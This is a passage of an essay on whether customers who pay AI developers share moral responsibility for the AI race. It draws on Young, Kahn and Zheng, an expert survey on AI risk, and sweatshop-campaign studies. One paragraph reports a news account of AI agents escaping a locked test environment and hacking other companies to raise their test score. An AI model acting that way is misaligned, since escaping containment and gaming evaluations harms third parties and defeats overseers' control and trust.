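The 0.9% for racing comes from a single company in the random sample, which represents nine companies. Across all the risks, the researchers found no correlation between how many companies acknowledged a risk and how severe the 272 experts in a companion survey thought it was. Of the 13 companies among the largest 100 that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals.

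Silence in an annual report is weak evidence of ignorance. Saeri and colleagues note that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. That fits the pattern in the table, since fraud and cyberattacks can cost a company money directly. Many of these companies have evidently examined the dangers of AI, but mainly the ones that could hurt them. The study leaves out governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not listed their shares at the time. The researchers gathered the documents in January and February 2026, more than six months before Coxon resigned.

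Ignorance has been a weaker excuse since September, when Hubinger's post drew more than 20 million views within a day. How much a buyer ought to have known still depends on who it is. A bank employs people to examine its suppliers, so it can easily find out about the race, whereas a student who pays for help with her essays has no such staff and less reason to look. Beck takes from Arendt the idea that people can be guilty of "thoughtlessness", a refusal to question themselves about what they are doing. A company that checks Claude carefully for data leaks but avoids asking what its payments support would come close to this.

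Disbelief can be a better excuse than ignorance. A buyer may have read the warnings and concluded that they are exaggerated, as Marcus thinks the warnings of extinction are. Honest disagreement reduces blame, unless the buyer simply settled on the more convenient belief. For this excuse to work, the buyer would also have to doubt the warnings about lesser catastrophes, which Marcus considers a real risk.

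### Are knowing buyers complicit?

Some philosophers would blame an informed buyer for the purchase itself. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally take part, even if their own part makes no difference. On this view, the subscriber cannot excuse herself by saying that OpenAI would have trained its models without her. But she intends to get help with her work, not to help build superintelligence, so it is doubtful that she takes part in Kutz's sense.

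In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that someone who freely and knowingly contributes to another person's wrongdoing is complicit to some degree, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's aim. The degree depends partly on how bad the wrong is and how much she contributes. A subscriber who has read Hubinger's post might then be slightly complicit, and a bank with a large contract more so.

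Buyers can be complicit only if the developers have done wrong, so if Anthropic is right to stay in the race, its customers are not accomplices. Nussbaum would not blame a subscriber who campaigns for safety rules, because the subscriber is not neglecting her responsibility. The subscriber can still be blamed for complicity, because she gives $20 a month to something she believes is wrong. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity is sometimes justified, and she could argue that ChatGPT makes her a more effective campaigner.

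Beck mentions a proposal to restate Young's idea of connection as "structural complicity". Nussbaum's objection seems a safer basis than complicity for blaming ordinary buyers. To call a buyer complicit, we would have to settle whether one subscription contributes anything and whether the developers are doing wrong. Even with both questions open, we can criticise a buyer who has known about the danger for years and done nothing.

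### Does blaming buyers protect developers?

Focusing on customers could help the companies they pay avoid blame. Arendt saw a similar problem in Germany after the war, where many people said that all Germans were guilty of the Nazis' crimes. As Beck recounts, she called this a "highly effective whitewash" for those who had actually done something. If millions of subscribers are all to blame, the few people who decide when to release a model are easier to overlook. Young had the opposite worry, that blaming a few culprits would excuse everyone else.

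Neither result follows logically. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* points out that a factory owner's guilt for dangerous conditions does not excuse the brands that demand faster and cheaper production. The brands' guilt does not excuse the owner either, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. Arendt responded to talk of collective guilt by insisting on the differences between what individual Germans had done. The same approach would assign far more blame to a chief executive who speeds up a release than to a subscriber.

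Public attention is limited, however, and a campaign aimed at subscribers' consciences may leave little of it for developers. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. They rated the responsibility of companies that only deploy AI at 3.8 out of 5 for racing, one of those companies' lowest scores but still substantial.

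The effect of holding buyers responsible depends on what people ask them to do. A bank that demands evidence of safety from Anthropic draws attention to the company, but a student who feels guilty about spending $20 does not. Governments have the most to gain from confusing demands like the bank's with guilt like the student's. Beck thinks Young played down what states can do to change unjust structures. A minister who urged the public to choose its AI carefully but proposed no law could take advantage of that.

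## Which buyers bear more responsibility than others?

A student and a health minister may both pay OpenAI, and in Young's model both share responsibility for the AI race, but it would be unreasonable to expect the same of them. Young offered four parameters (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) to help each participant decide what to do. They also allow a rough comparison between participants, although she was wary of that use.

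The table compares a person with a $20 monthly subscription, a hospital network whose record system includes a model, a software company that sells other businesses a product with a model built in, and the government of a country where a frontier developer is based. The ratings are judgements and do not come from a formula.

| Buyer | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
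| Subscriber | Very low | Low: saves some time | Survival; loses little if the race slows | Low, unless already in an organised group |
| Hospital network | Low | Medium: less paperwork, better care | Survival; reliable models | High: hospitals often buy jointly |
| Software company | Medium: picks the model its customers use | High: its product improves with each release | Survival, but also new models to sell | Medium: has trade bodies, but distrusts rivals |
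| National government | High: can pass laws | High: tax revenue, military uses | Survival, but also staying ahead of other states | High: ministries, allied states |

### Power and who holds it

One subscriber provides a few billionths of Anthropic's revenue and has nobody at the company to negotiate with. Large customers matter far more as a group, but an average one still contributes little. By Sacra's figures for the year to September 2026, about 160 average large customers provided 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and it took about 1.5 million small customers to provide the same share. The hospital network may not be a direct customer. If it gets its model through the supplier of its record system, Anthropic may not know it exists, and any influence it has is over the supplier.

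The software company has more power than its own spending gives it, because it chooses a model on behalf of all its customers and can move their work to a rival developer. Their marketplaces give Amazon, Google and Microsoft this kind of power on a much larger scale, but these companies are odd candidates for a customers' campaign because they are also Anthropic's investors and rivals.

A government's power comes mainly from law, since a ministry cannot forbid a training run by cancelling a contract, however large. The rating in the table would be much lower for Malawi, whose parliament can regulate what companies sell there but has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco.

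Barry and Macdonald doubt that anyone can apply this parameter reliably. They argue that tracing who could change a worldwide process is no easier than tracing who caused the harm. The objection has force for the hospital network, since nobody knows whether a complaint to its supplier would reach Anthropic or have any effect there. It is much weaker for coarse comparisons, since we can see without tracing anything that a legislature has more influence over developers than a subscriber does.

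### Two meanings of privilege

All four buyers are privileged compared with the Malawian farmer, who runs the same risk and gets almost nothing in return. But some gain more than others. The software company does especially well, because each release improves its product without the company doing any research, and price cuts such as OpenAI's in July lower its costs. The hospital network saves staff time and passes some of the benefit on to patients. The government collects tax from the developer and its employees, and can use the models in its armed forces.

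Barry and Macdonald point out that Young sometimes used "privilege" to mean benefiting from the unjust process and sometimes to mean being able to change one's behaviour without serious hardship. A person can be privileged in one sense but not the other. Sweatshop conditions tend to be worst in factories that supply the cheapest shops, so poorer shoppers probably benefit more from those conditions than richer shoppers do, even though richer shoppers could more easily afford to buy elsewhere.

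AI subscribers divide in the same way. A student whose parents cannot afford a tutor may gain far more from a $20-a-month chatbot subscription than a lawyer who uses the same chatbot to tidy up emails. The student bears more responsibility if privilege means benefit, but the lawyer bears more if it means being able to change easily. The table treats privilege as benefit. If it used ease of change instead, the subscriber's rating would rise, because cancelling is easy, and the software company's would fall, because it might go bankrupt without a model to sell.

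Young singled out privileged people largely because they have resources and can adapt, which supports using the second sense. That sense also seems the fairer way to decide how much to ask of the student. But it can't be the only test for companies, because a firm could then reduce its responsibility by making itself dependent on Claude. A company that chose to build its business on the race, and profits from it, has a weaker claim to be spared the burden of changing.

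### Does everyone have the same interest?

Young's criterion of interest helps distinguish people's responsibilities in the garment trade, where seamstresses want change and most brands do not. It works badly for a risk of extinction, because an insurer, a schoolteacher and Anthropic's chief executive all presumably want to live.

Buyers differ more in what they would lose if development slowed down. The subscriber would wait longer for a better chatbot. The software company would have fewer improvements to sell, though it would lose much less if its competitors had to wait too. Similarly, a government worried about a rival state may have a strong interest in a slowdown, but only if everybody takes part. Whether such a buyer has an interest in change therefore depends on whether the change would bind its rivals as well.

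The hospital network also has an interest in models that don't invent a patient's allergies. This gives it a reason to test what it buys, but not necessarily to care about the race, because a developer whose model summarises medical records accurately can still be taking reckless risks with its next model.

The people with the clearest interest in change may not be buyers. The Malawian farmer bears the risk without the benefits, but if she buys no AI and takes no other part in the race, she has no political responsibility for it under Young's participation condition. Garment workers do take part in the process that harms them, and Young valued their involvement because they know what happens in the factories. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's research staff, who know the most because they see how unreleased models behave. But their pay and shares usually depend on the company's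 success, which gives them a financial reason to continue the race.

### Who is already organised?

Collective ability is easier to judge, because it depends on organisations that already exist. A university that buys AI for tens of thousands of students and staff already has committees that review contracts, and it meets other universities through national associations. A medical association may buy little AI, but it can tell its members what to expect of the companies that do business with them. Ministries can agree to put the same terms in all their contracts. The 160 large customers who make up 1% of Anthropic's revenue could in principle meet in one room, whereas 1.5 million subscribers would need a mass movement to act together.

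The parameter also distinguishes between people who pay the same. A nurse with a $20 subscription who belongs to a trade union can put the subject on an agenda, while a self-employed translator with the same subscription may not be able to. Union membership adds to the nurse's responsibility because it makes her efforts more likely to achieve something, which gives her a reason to make them. Young did not mean this added responsibility as a penalty, and membership also lets the nurse share the work.

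### When the parameters conflict

The table only partly ranks the four buyers. If we set aside interest, which barely distinguishes them, the government rates at least as high as every other buyer on each remaining parameter, and the subscriber rates lowest on all of them. The government therefore bears the most responsibility and the subscriber the least, however we weight the parameters. We can't rank the hospital network and the software company this way, because the company has more power and gains more, but the hospital network is better placed to act with others. Someone who thinks that those who profit should bear more of the burden will expect more of the company, while someone who cares only about results might start with the hospital network.

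Even this partial ranking depends on treating privilege as benefit. If privilege instead means being able to change easily, the subscriber has more of it than the hospital network and perhaps more than the government. Few people would conclude that she bears more responsibility than a government, because the government has so much more power. But that judgement gives power more weight than privilege, and Young declined to say how much weight each should have.

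Barry and Macdonald read Young as anxious to avoid saying that some agents have more responsibility than others. This is hard to reconcile fully with her examples, since she expected more of Gap's executives than of a shopkeeper.

Barry and Macdonald see a practical problem with Young's reluctance. The liability model defines fairly precisely who is liable for what, so courts and other institutions can enforce it. A software company that decides for itself what its responsibility requires can always decide that it has done enough. This is a serious weakness if the aim is enforcement. It matters less to a campaigner deciding whether to write to a ministry or a translator, because a rough ranking of extreme cases is enough for that choice.

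In the cases between the extremes, the parameters are more useful for deciding how a buyer should act than for judging how much responsibility it bears. The hospital network has little power alone but many potential allies, so it would do better to work through a hospital association than to write to Anthropic by itself. The software company has some power but also an interest in fast releases, so other people will probably have to press it to use that power.

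### How experts divide the responsibility

The survey of AI risk experts mentioned earlier provides a check on these judgements. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how severe various AI risks are and who should deal with them. Each had worked in a relevant role for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior among them. The specialists gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

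The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy around the world. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Only two other risks had an average severity as high.

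The estimate fell to about 7% assuming companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk. One expert thought a little coordination would be enough to cool the race. Developers could, for example, jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. Another expected competition to push firms to release models they knew were dangerous, as had happened with cars and chemicals.

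These numbers are informed opinions, and they may be too high. Sixty-eight of the experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than extinction, so the 16.6% cannot replace the one percentage point assumed in the earlier calculation about a single subscription. The answers are more than a year old, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year after the survey began.

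The experts then rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far a group should lead or initiate efforts against the risk), capability (having the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far the group causes or contributes to the harm).

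Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it received median ratings of 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues report that users had at most moderate responsibility, but later describe deployers, infrastructure providers and users as having "moderate to high responsibility across many risks".

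The survey categorizes groups by what they do with AI, not what they pay for, so none of its ratings isolates the responsibility that comes from funding a developer. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, defines users as those who rely on AI systems without significantly modifying them, and deployers as those who put the systems into products or services. The subscriber is therefore a user, and the hospital network and the software company are mainly deployers. The government is a deployer when it buys AI for its ministries and a governance actor when it makes laws.

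Infrastructure providers, a category that includes the cloud companies, received comparatively low ratings. This is surprising given how much of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud companies. One expert dissented, arguing in a comment about discrimination that infrastructure providers control which models are available and at what price. The category also includes companies that only supply data, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of business have different responsibilities.

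### Why the most vulnerable are not the most responsible

Users and affected members of the public had the highest ratings for vulnerability, usually 4 to 5. These are compatible with their lower ratings for responsibility because the survey defined vulnerability as being exposed to a risk and likely to suffer from it. Airline passengers are the most likely to die in a crash, but engineers and regulators are the ones who can prevent it. AI developers decide how to build a model and what limits to place on it before any customer sees it. Saeri and colleagues argue that anything users do afterwards would be too late or too small to prevent the worst harms.

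Some experts wanted to give users more responsibility. One compared general-purpose models to knives and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. The comment was about discrimination, which a user can commit directly. A subscriber who helps fund the race is much further from the danger, so the comparison gives little reason to raise her responsibility rating for racing.

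The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design. As a large company, it might prefer developers and governments to take most of the responsibility. But it had no influence on the analysis, and the result resembles how responsibility is usually divided in aviation and medicine, so there is little reason to suspect bias.

The experts largely agree with Young that more responsibility goes with more power. Their idea of capability covers much of what she meant by power and collective ability, and their idea of causal influence is close to her idea of contributing to a process. They seem to disagree with her about victims. One expert wrote that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Young thought victims could share responsibility without reducing that of the powerful.

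Part of this disagreement comes from the survey's wording, which was about who should lead or initiate efforts. Young asks participants to join with others, and most people who join a campaign do not lead it. A moderate rating is also well above no responsibility. The experts gave a single score for obligation, capability and causal influence together, so a 3 for users could mean they can do little, they cause little of the harm, or it would be unfair to expect more of them. None of the three covers who profits from a risk, so the survey cannot show whether privilege should count. Experts on AI risk know a great deal about what developers and users can do, but they have no special authority on what is fair.

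Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers and governments should keep primary responsibility, and that other groups should add further layers of protection. They also warn that competition may weaken both developers and governments at once, since a developer that takes more care can lose ground to its rivals, and developers under this pressure may lobby governments for weaker rules. Customers would then be one of the few groups that developers still had a commercial reason to listen to.

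## What does the model ask buyers to do?

A subscriber who worries about the AI race might cancel her subscription and tell nobody. For Young, this would not fulfil her responsibility, because the race would continue unchanged. A better start would be to persuade her colleagues that the race is unacceptable and that they can help change it.

OpenAI also learns very little from a silent cancellation, because it cannot distinguish a customer who fears extinction from one who got bored with the chatbot. If a thousand customers leave together and publish their reasons, the company, its investors and legislators all learn what would bring them back.

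Kahn (2018), in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, gives further reasons for putting organising before abstaining. Anyone who tried to avoid contributing to every structural injustice would have to withdraw from much of social life. A milder duty to stop contributing where stopping is easy would still take a lot of research, and it would do little for the victims because so many other people would carry on. Working together to change the rules burdens each person less and is more likely to succeed.

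Some of these reasons are weaker for AI. Many buyers could give it up, and a subscriber already knows that she pays OpenAI. But canceling her subscription still does almost nothing for the farmer in Malawi.

Kahn also explains why contributors in particular have to organise. People may put on a firework display, but they must take precautions against hurting anyone. Similarly, people who are likely to go on contributing to an injustice must take reasonable precautions, and Kahn thinks the right precaution is to work with others to end it. Under this reasoning, former customers have less responsibility than Young might have wanted. Someone who has given up AI for good no longer expects to contribute, so she has only the duty to promote justice that everyone has.

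### Using the roles people already have

Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, proposes that people push for change through the roles they already hold, such as parent, employee or citizen, so joining with others need not mean becoming a full-time campaigner. A role is a set of expectations that apply to a person because of her relationships with others. For example, students expect a teacher to set exercises and comment on them. These expectations never cover every detail, so each teacher forms her own idea of what a good teacher does, which Zheng calls a role-ideal.

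Roles help keep societies as they are, because people who depart from them usually face disapproval or worse. But roles also give people the means to change things. A professor can ask to see the dean or sign an open letter. Staff, students and former students don't individually control the university, but once all three groups have written in, a sympathetic dean under pressure from other administrators has more freedom to act.

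Zheng thinks this answers people who say that fighting injustice is not their job. Their job already includes performing their roles well, which means asking what the role is for and how it affects other people. On this view, a hospital's purchasing manager who never asks whether a supplier is taking reckless risks is not doing the job well. Zheng's view also doesn't excuse a manager who says that one purchase makes no difference, because the structure consists partly of how people act in their roles. That may settle whether the manager is responsible, but it doesn't show how much good one manager's questions would do.

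The proposal suits employees better than private customers. People expect little of a ChatGPT subscriber beyond payment, so she can probably do more as a nurse, a union member or a voter. People also disagree about what makes someone good at a role, and another purchasing manager may think the job is to get the lowest price. Zheng accepts that the theory cannot settle such disputes, but it does give both managers a reason to argue the point.

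### Kahn's two duties

Kahn is more definite about what individuals owe. In her later article on aggregate harm, she compares whole sets of moral rules and asks whether anyone could reasonably reject one set because a better one is available. She assumes that most people, but not all, will follow the rules.

The first duty Kahn describes is the collectivization duty, which is to act towards forming or strengthening a body able to prevent the harm. That body will usually be a government, which can share the burden fairly, make people comply, and choose one rule where several would work. Without such a decision, one worried customer might boycott OpenAI, another might switch to Anthropic, and a third might do nothing because the other two's efforts seem futile. Kahn argues that if people could organise instead, they could reasonably reject a rule that demanded large private sacrifices with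 no assurance that enough others would join in.

Nobody can say in advance everything this duty requires, because people have to adjust to what others do. A buyer might join an existing campaign, pressure a government, or start a group if none exists. Kahn would judge the buyer on whether these efforts were sensible, since their success depends on other people. She thinks Young's talk of sharing responsibility for an outcome makes it too easy to blame someone who worked hard for a campaign that failed.

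But organising can take years, and people threatened with serious harm in the meantime could reasonably reject a morality that let everyone else carry on. Kahn therefore adds a duty of restraint, which requires people to refrain from acts of a kind that together threaten serious harm soon, if refraining could help prevent it. The duty applies when the harm is a real risk but not yet certain, and when organising has no reasonable prospect of succeeding quickly. It ends once an effective authority is in place, and people must then follow that authority's rules and check that it does its work.

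Kahn would not forbid every act that sometimes adds up to harm, since that would stop any affluent person from moving to a working-class district. She also allows exceptions based on need. A city might ban petrol and diesel cars from its centre to protect people with asthma, but exempt disabled drivers. A similar exception for AI would let a blind man keep the chatbot that reads his letters aloud, while a company might have to give up its automated birthday greetings.

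### Do short forecasts bring restraint to the fore?

According to Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, people building AI think a catastrophe could come by the end of the decade. One incident makes such short forecasts harder to dismiss, though it was far from a catastrophe itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their test score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt.

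Organising may well be too slow. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may oppose it.

Restraint by buyers may not work faster than a new law, because lower sales would slow the race mainly by discouraging developers from signing their next computing contracts. If a catastrophic model were six months away, both a fall in spending and a new law would probably come too late. If it were twenty years away, people would have time to organise. Restraint matters most in between, when a law may come too late but developers still have to raise money for the computing that the dangerous model needs. A forecast of catastrophe by the end of the decade falls roughly in that range.

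Short forecasts therefore strengthen the case for restraint, but they do not make organising pointless. Investors would react to a public announcement by many large customers long before the lost revenue showed up in a developer's accounts. A customer who cuts spending privately gives up this advantage.

### Learning, bargaining and holding back

According to Kahn, a person's first step is to investigate the situation and the options for changing it. Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, adds that people should reasonably consider rival explanations of an injustice and have reasons for the one they act on. Otherwise, well-intentioned actions can make matters worse. A buyer who thinks commercial competition drives the race will look for ways to change contracts, while one who blames rivalry between America and China may put more effort into supporting a treaty.

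Buyers can also learn about their own suppliers. Developers publish risk reports, and outside evaluators review some of them. A bank should have someone read the reports and reviews for each developer it pays, and ask about anything the reviewers could not check. For a student, reading a good summary is probably enough. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Buyers who find the published documents uninformative could say so while officials are still deciding how to implement it.

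Buyers can make their purchases depend on safety. A contract could require the developer to report serious incidents to its customers and let outsiders test each new model before release. It could also allow customers to leave without penalty if the developer breaks its own safety policy. Anthropic can easily refuse one average customer, so buyers would do better to agree on terms and present them together. Buyers that compete with each other would need legal advice before jointly refusing to buy, because competition law restricts some boycotts.

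Companies and public bodies could also disclose which developers' models they rely on, for what, and roughly how much they pay. Disclosure would take little effort and would help buyers with the same supplier find one another. It would also show which services would stop if a supplier had to withdraw a model.

Holding back spending is a greater sacrifice for buyers, but it need not mean giving up AI. A company could postpone new uses, avoid long contracts with minimum payments, or keep an adequate older model instead of paying more for the latest one. These choices reduce developers' reward for moving fast while preserving the company's most important uses of AI. They do little if the company spends the money with a rival developer instead.

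### Which laws should buyers support?

Kahn's preference for government makes supporting legislation an obvious option for buyers, but leaves open which law they should support. AI company employees made one modest proposal in July, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) argues that this groundwork has to come early, because companies and governments that wait will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. A buyer can support the request without deciding whether a slowdown is necessary now, but building the tools would not oblige anyone to use them.

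In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes binding rules, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Some critics want regulation but don't trust AI companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, agrees that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, objects to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The worry is reasonable, since a company with billions in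 revenue can afford paperwork that might ruin a newcomer. It is also a reason for buyers to help write the rules. A hospital association, for example, has its own interests, including low prices, but it has no lead over rival developers to protect.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the whole approach. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than official approval, to discipline developers. Liability has advantages for ordinary accidents, because officials do not have to predict what will go wrong. But it has the same gap as the liability model that Young criticised, and catastrophe widens that gap. No developer could compensate the families of millions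 of dead, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, so his plan may not get far as it stands. Buyers might do better to press for single measures that could pass without the rest, such as mandatory outside testing.

### A hospital network's year

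The hospital network in the earlier comparison gets its model through the supplier of its record system. Suppose it spends $400,000 a year on AI and belongs to a purchasing group with 149 similar networks. Together they spend $60 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The group would have little direct influence over Anthropic, but it could matter a great deal to the record supplier, which chooses the model and contracts with the developer.

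In the first three months, the network could find out whose model it uses and have someone read the developer's latest risk report and an outside review. It already has people in suitable roles. The purchasing manager can question the supplier, a senior doctor can ask how the wards would cope if the model became unavailable, and a board member can put the subject on the agenda.

By the middle of the year, the network could ask the purchasing group to adopt common safety terms for its next contract with the record supplier. The network could also state in its annual report what it relies on, and ask its hospital association to support compulsory outside testing. It could postpone using the model for work that patients would not miss, such as writing marketing material, and keep a working alternative for essential tasks.

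If the purchasing group rejects the terms, the network has not failed in its duty. On Kahn's account, the network must respond to the setback, perhaps by finding out what the opposing members objected to and trying again with those who voted in favour.

It would be too much to ask the network to switch off a tool that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, because patients could suffer at once and the developer would hardly notice. The network also should not divert money from nursing to investigate whether the developer can control its future models, since the developer's own specialists cannot settle that. But the exception for need covers only the uses that patients need, so the drug warnings do not justify buying a marketing tool. And if the network dismantles every alternative to the AI model, it has partly created its own need for it.

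### Can a buyer pay for safety work instead?

A subscriber with more money than time may prefer to keep her subscription and donate to AI safety. The cost model mentioned earlier assumes that each dollar of revenue typically adds about $7 to a developer's valuation, and that developers raise and spend 5% to 20% of their valuation. It also assumes that the harm from all AI companies' spending in 2026, which it estimates at $66 billion, would disappear if funding for AI safety, then roughly $30 million to $100 million a year, rose 10- to 100-fold.

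Taking 10% for the share raised and $3 billion for the cost of cancelling all the harm, a $240 subscription would require a donation of:

240 × 7 × 0.10 ÷ 66,000,000,000 × 3,000,000,000 ≈ $7.60

The donation rises to about $262, more than the subscription, if we use less favourable inputs: a 20% share, a cost of $10 billion and Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of 36 times its revenue.

If developers spend twice as much as expected and nothing else changes, the calculation oddly halves the required donation, because each subscription pays for a smaller share of the total. But a race twice as large would presumably do more harm and cost more to cancel. The assumption that money alone can make AI safe is an even bigger problem, and the model's creator admits that it is false.

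If the subscriber's donation reduced the danger by exactly as much as her subscription increased it, the farmer in Malawi would face no extra risk because of her. That would be a good reason to donate, but the farmer would have no more control over the race than before, so the domination would remain.

Kahn argues in a footnote that compensation cannot end a structural injustice, because the injustice lies partly in how a system treats people and not only in what they end up with. She makes an exception for money used to change the system, for example to found an organisation or persuade legislators, because it funds collective action. By this standard, a donation to a group campaigning for outside testing can fulfil part of a buyer's duty. A donation to technical research may make a catastrophe less likely, but developers remain just as free to impose the risk.

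A donation cannot permanently fulfill the duty, because the duty includes responding to what other people do. A nurse who gives $240 to a campaign but refuses to mention it at her union has neglected something only a member could do. Lenczewska and Yuan use Zheng's model to make a similar case against effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good. They argue that responsibility for structural injustice demands more commitment than effective altruists suppose. For a self-employed translator with no union and few contacts, though, money may be her most useful contribution.

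### Is this too demanding or too vague?

A buyer who takes part in many injustices cannot work on all of them. Zheng argues that people can do much of the work in roles they already have, without taking up politics separately. A purchasing manager who already has to question suppliers, for example, can add a question about safety. But the approach also demands more of people, because Zheng expects them to think about injustice in all their roles, at home as well as at work.

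Kahn offers more relief by suggesting that concentrating on one injustice may excuse a person for making no progress on others. A subscriber who spends her evenings campaigning for tenants like Sandy could then leave the AI race mostly to other people, but she would have a weaker excuse for ignoring things that take a few minutes, such as signing a petition. Large companies cannot use this excuse so easily, because they have enough staff to work on several problems at once.

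The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Kahn requires sensible efforts but does not specify how many, and Zheng lets people interpret their own roles. A company could read one risk report, send one letter and claim to have met its responsibility. A fixed rule, such as donating a dollar for every dollar spent on AI, would be much easier to check. But it would require the same of a student and a bank that spend the same amount, and it would not require either to cooperate with anyone.

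The duties become more definite once we know who the buyer is. Saying that a hospital network should propose safety terms to its purchasing group before the next contract is much less vague than saying that everyone should help change the AI race. Other people can then ask the network what it learned about its supplier, whom it tried to work with, and what it did when they refused. A network that can't answer any of these questions after a year has not done enough, even though nobody can say exactly how much is enough.

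## Can buyers acting together change the course of AI companies?

The best measurements of what customers can achieve together come from the clothing trade. In the 1990s, American campaigners attacked Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions at their suppliers' factories in Indonesia. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, used the Indonesian government's annual survey of nearly every manufacturer in the country to work out how the campaigns had affected workers' wages and jobs.

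They compared changes in two groups of factories over the same period. In 1990 exporters of textiles, clothing and shoes paid unskilled workers an average of $623 a year, in 1996 dollars, while exporters in other industries paid $824. By 1996 the averages were $886 and $905, according to a companion article, *Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005). Average wages rose by $263 in the industries that campaigners attacked and by $81 in the others.

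The campaigns may not explain all of the $182 difference. Over the same years the Indonesian government, under pressure from Washington, more than doubled the real minimum wage, which would help the worst-paid industries most. Harrison and Scorse therefore also looked at foreign-owned and exporting clothing and shoe factories, comparing those in the districts where activists concentrated their efforts with those elsewhere in Indonesia. Unskilled workers' real wages grew by an extra 20% to 25% in the targeted districts. Skilled workers' wages grew no faster there than elsewhere, as one would expect if the pressure came from campaigns about the lowest-paid.

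The minimum wage reduced employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant job losses from the campaigns. Targeted firms did invest less and earn lower profits, and their smaller plants were more likely to close. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), an early version of the study, reports that hiring at the surviving plants made up for the closures.

Nike could easily afford the increase. Wages made up less than 5% of the price of its shoes, so doubling them would add less than $5 to a $100 pair. Harrison and Scorse doubt that campaigns would work as well where profit margins are thin and customers don't know the brand. They also warn that the gains could be temporary, since Nike was already moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia. Their figures stop in 1996 because a currency crisis in 1997 made later changes almost impossible to interpret.

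A later study, Makioka's *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment* (2021), finds that the campaigns did reduce employment at multinational companies in Indonesia. Makioka thinks earlier studies missed this because they compared firms that differed in other ways. For example, if Nike's suppliers were already growing faster than the comparison plants, a slowdown in their hiring could look like no change.

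Studies of Bangladesh disagree in a similar way. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, Western brands enforced two safety agreements at their suppliers. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) estimates that the response to the disaster improved working conditions by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, and raised wages by about 10%. The response included a higher minimum wage, so these gains cannot all be credited to the brands' customers. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017, than it would have had otherwise. Both studies could be right, since workers who kept their jobs may have earned more while others lost theirs.

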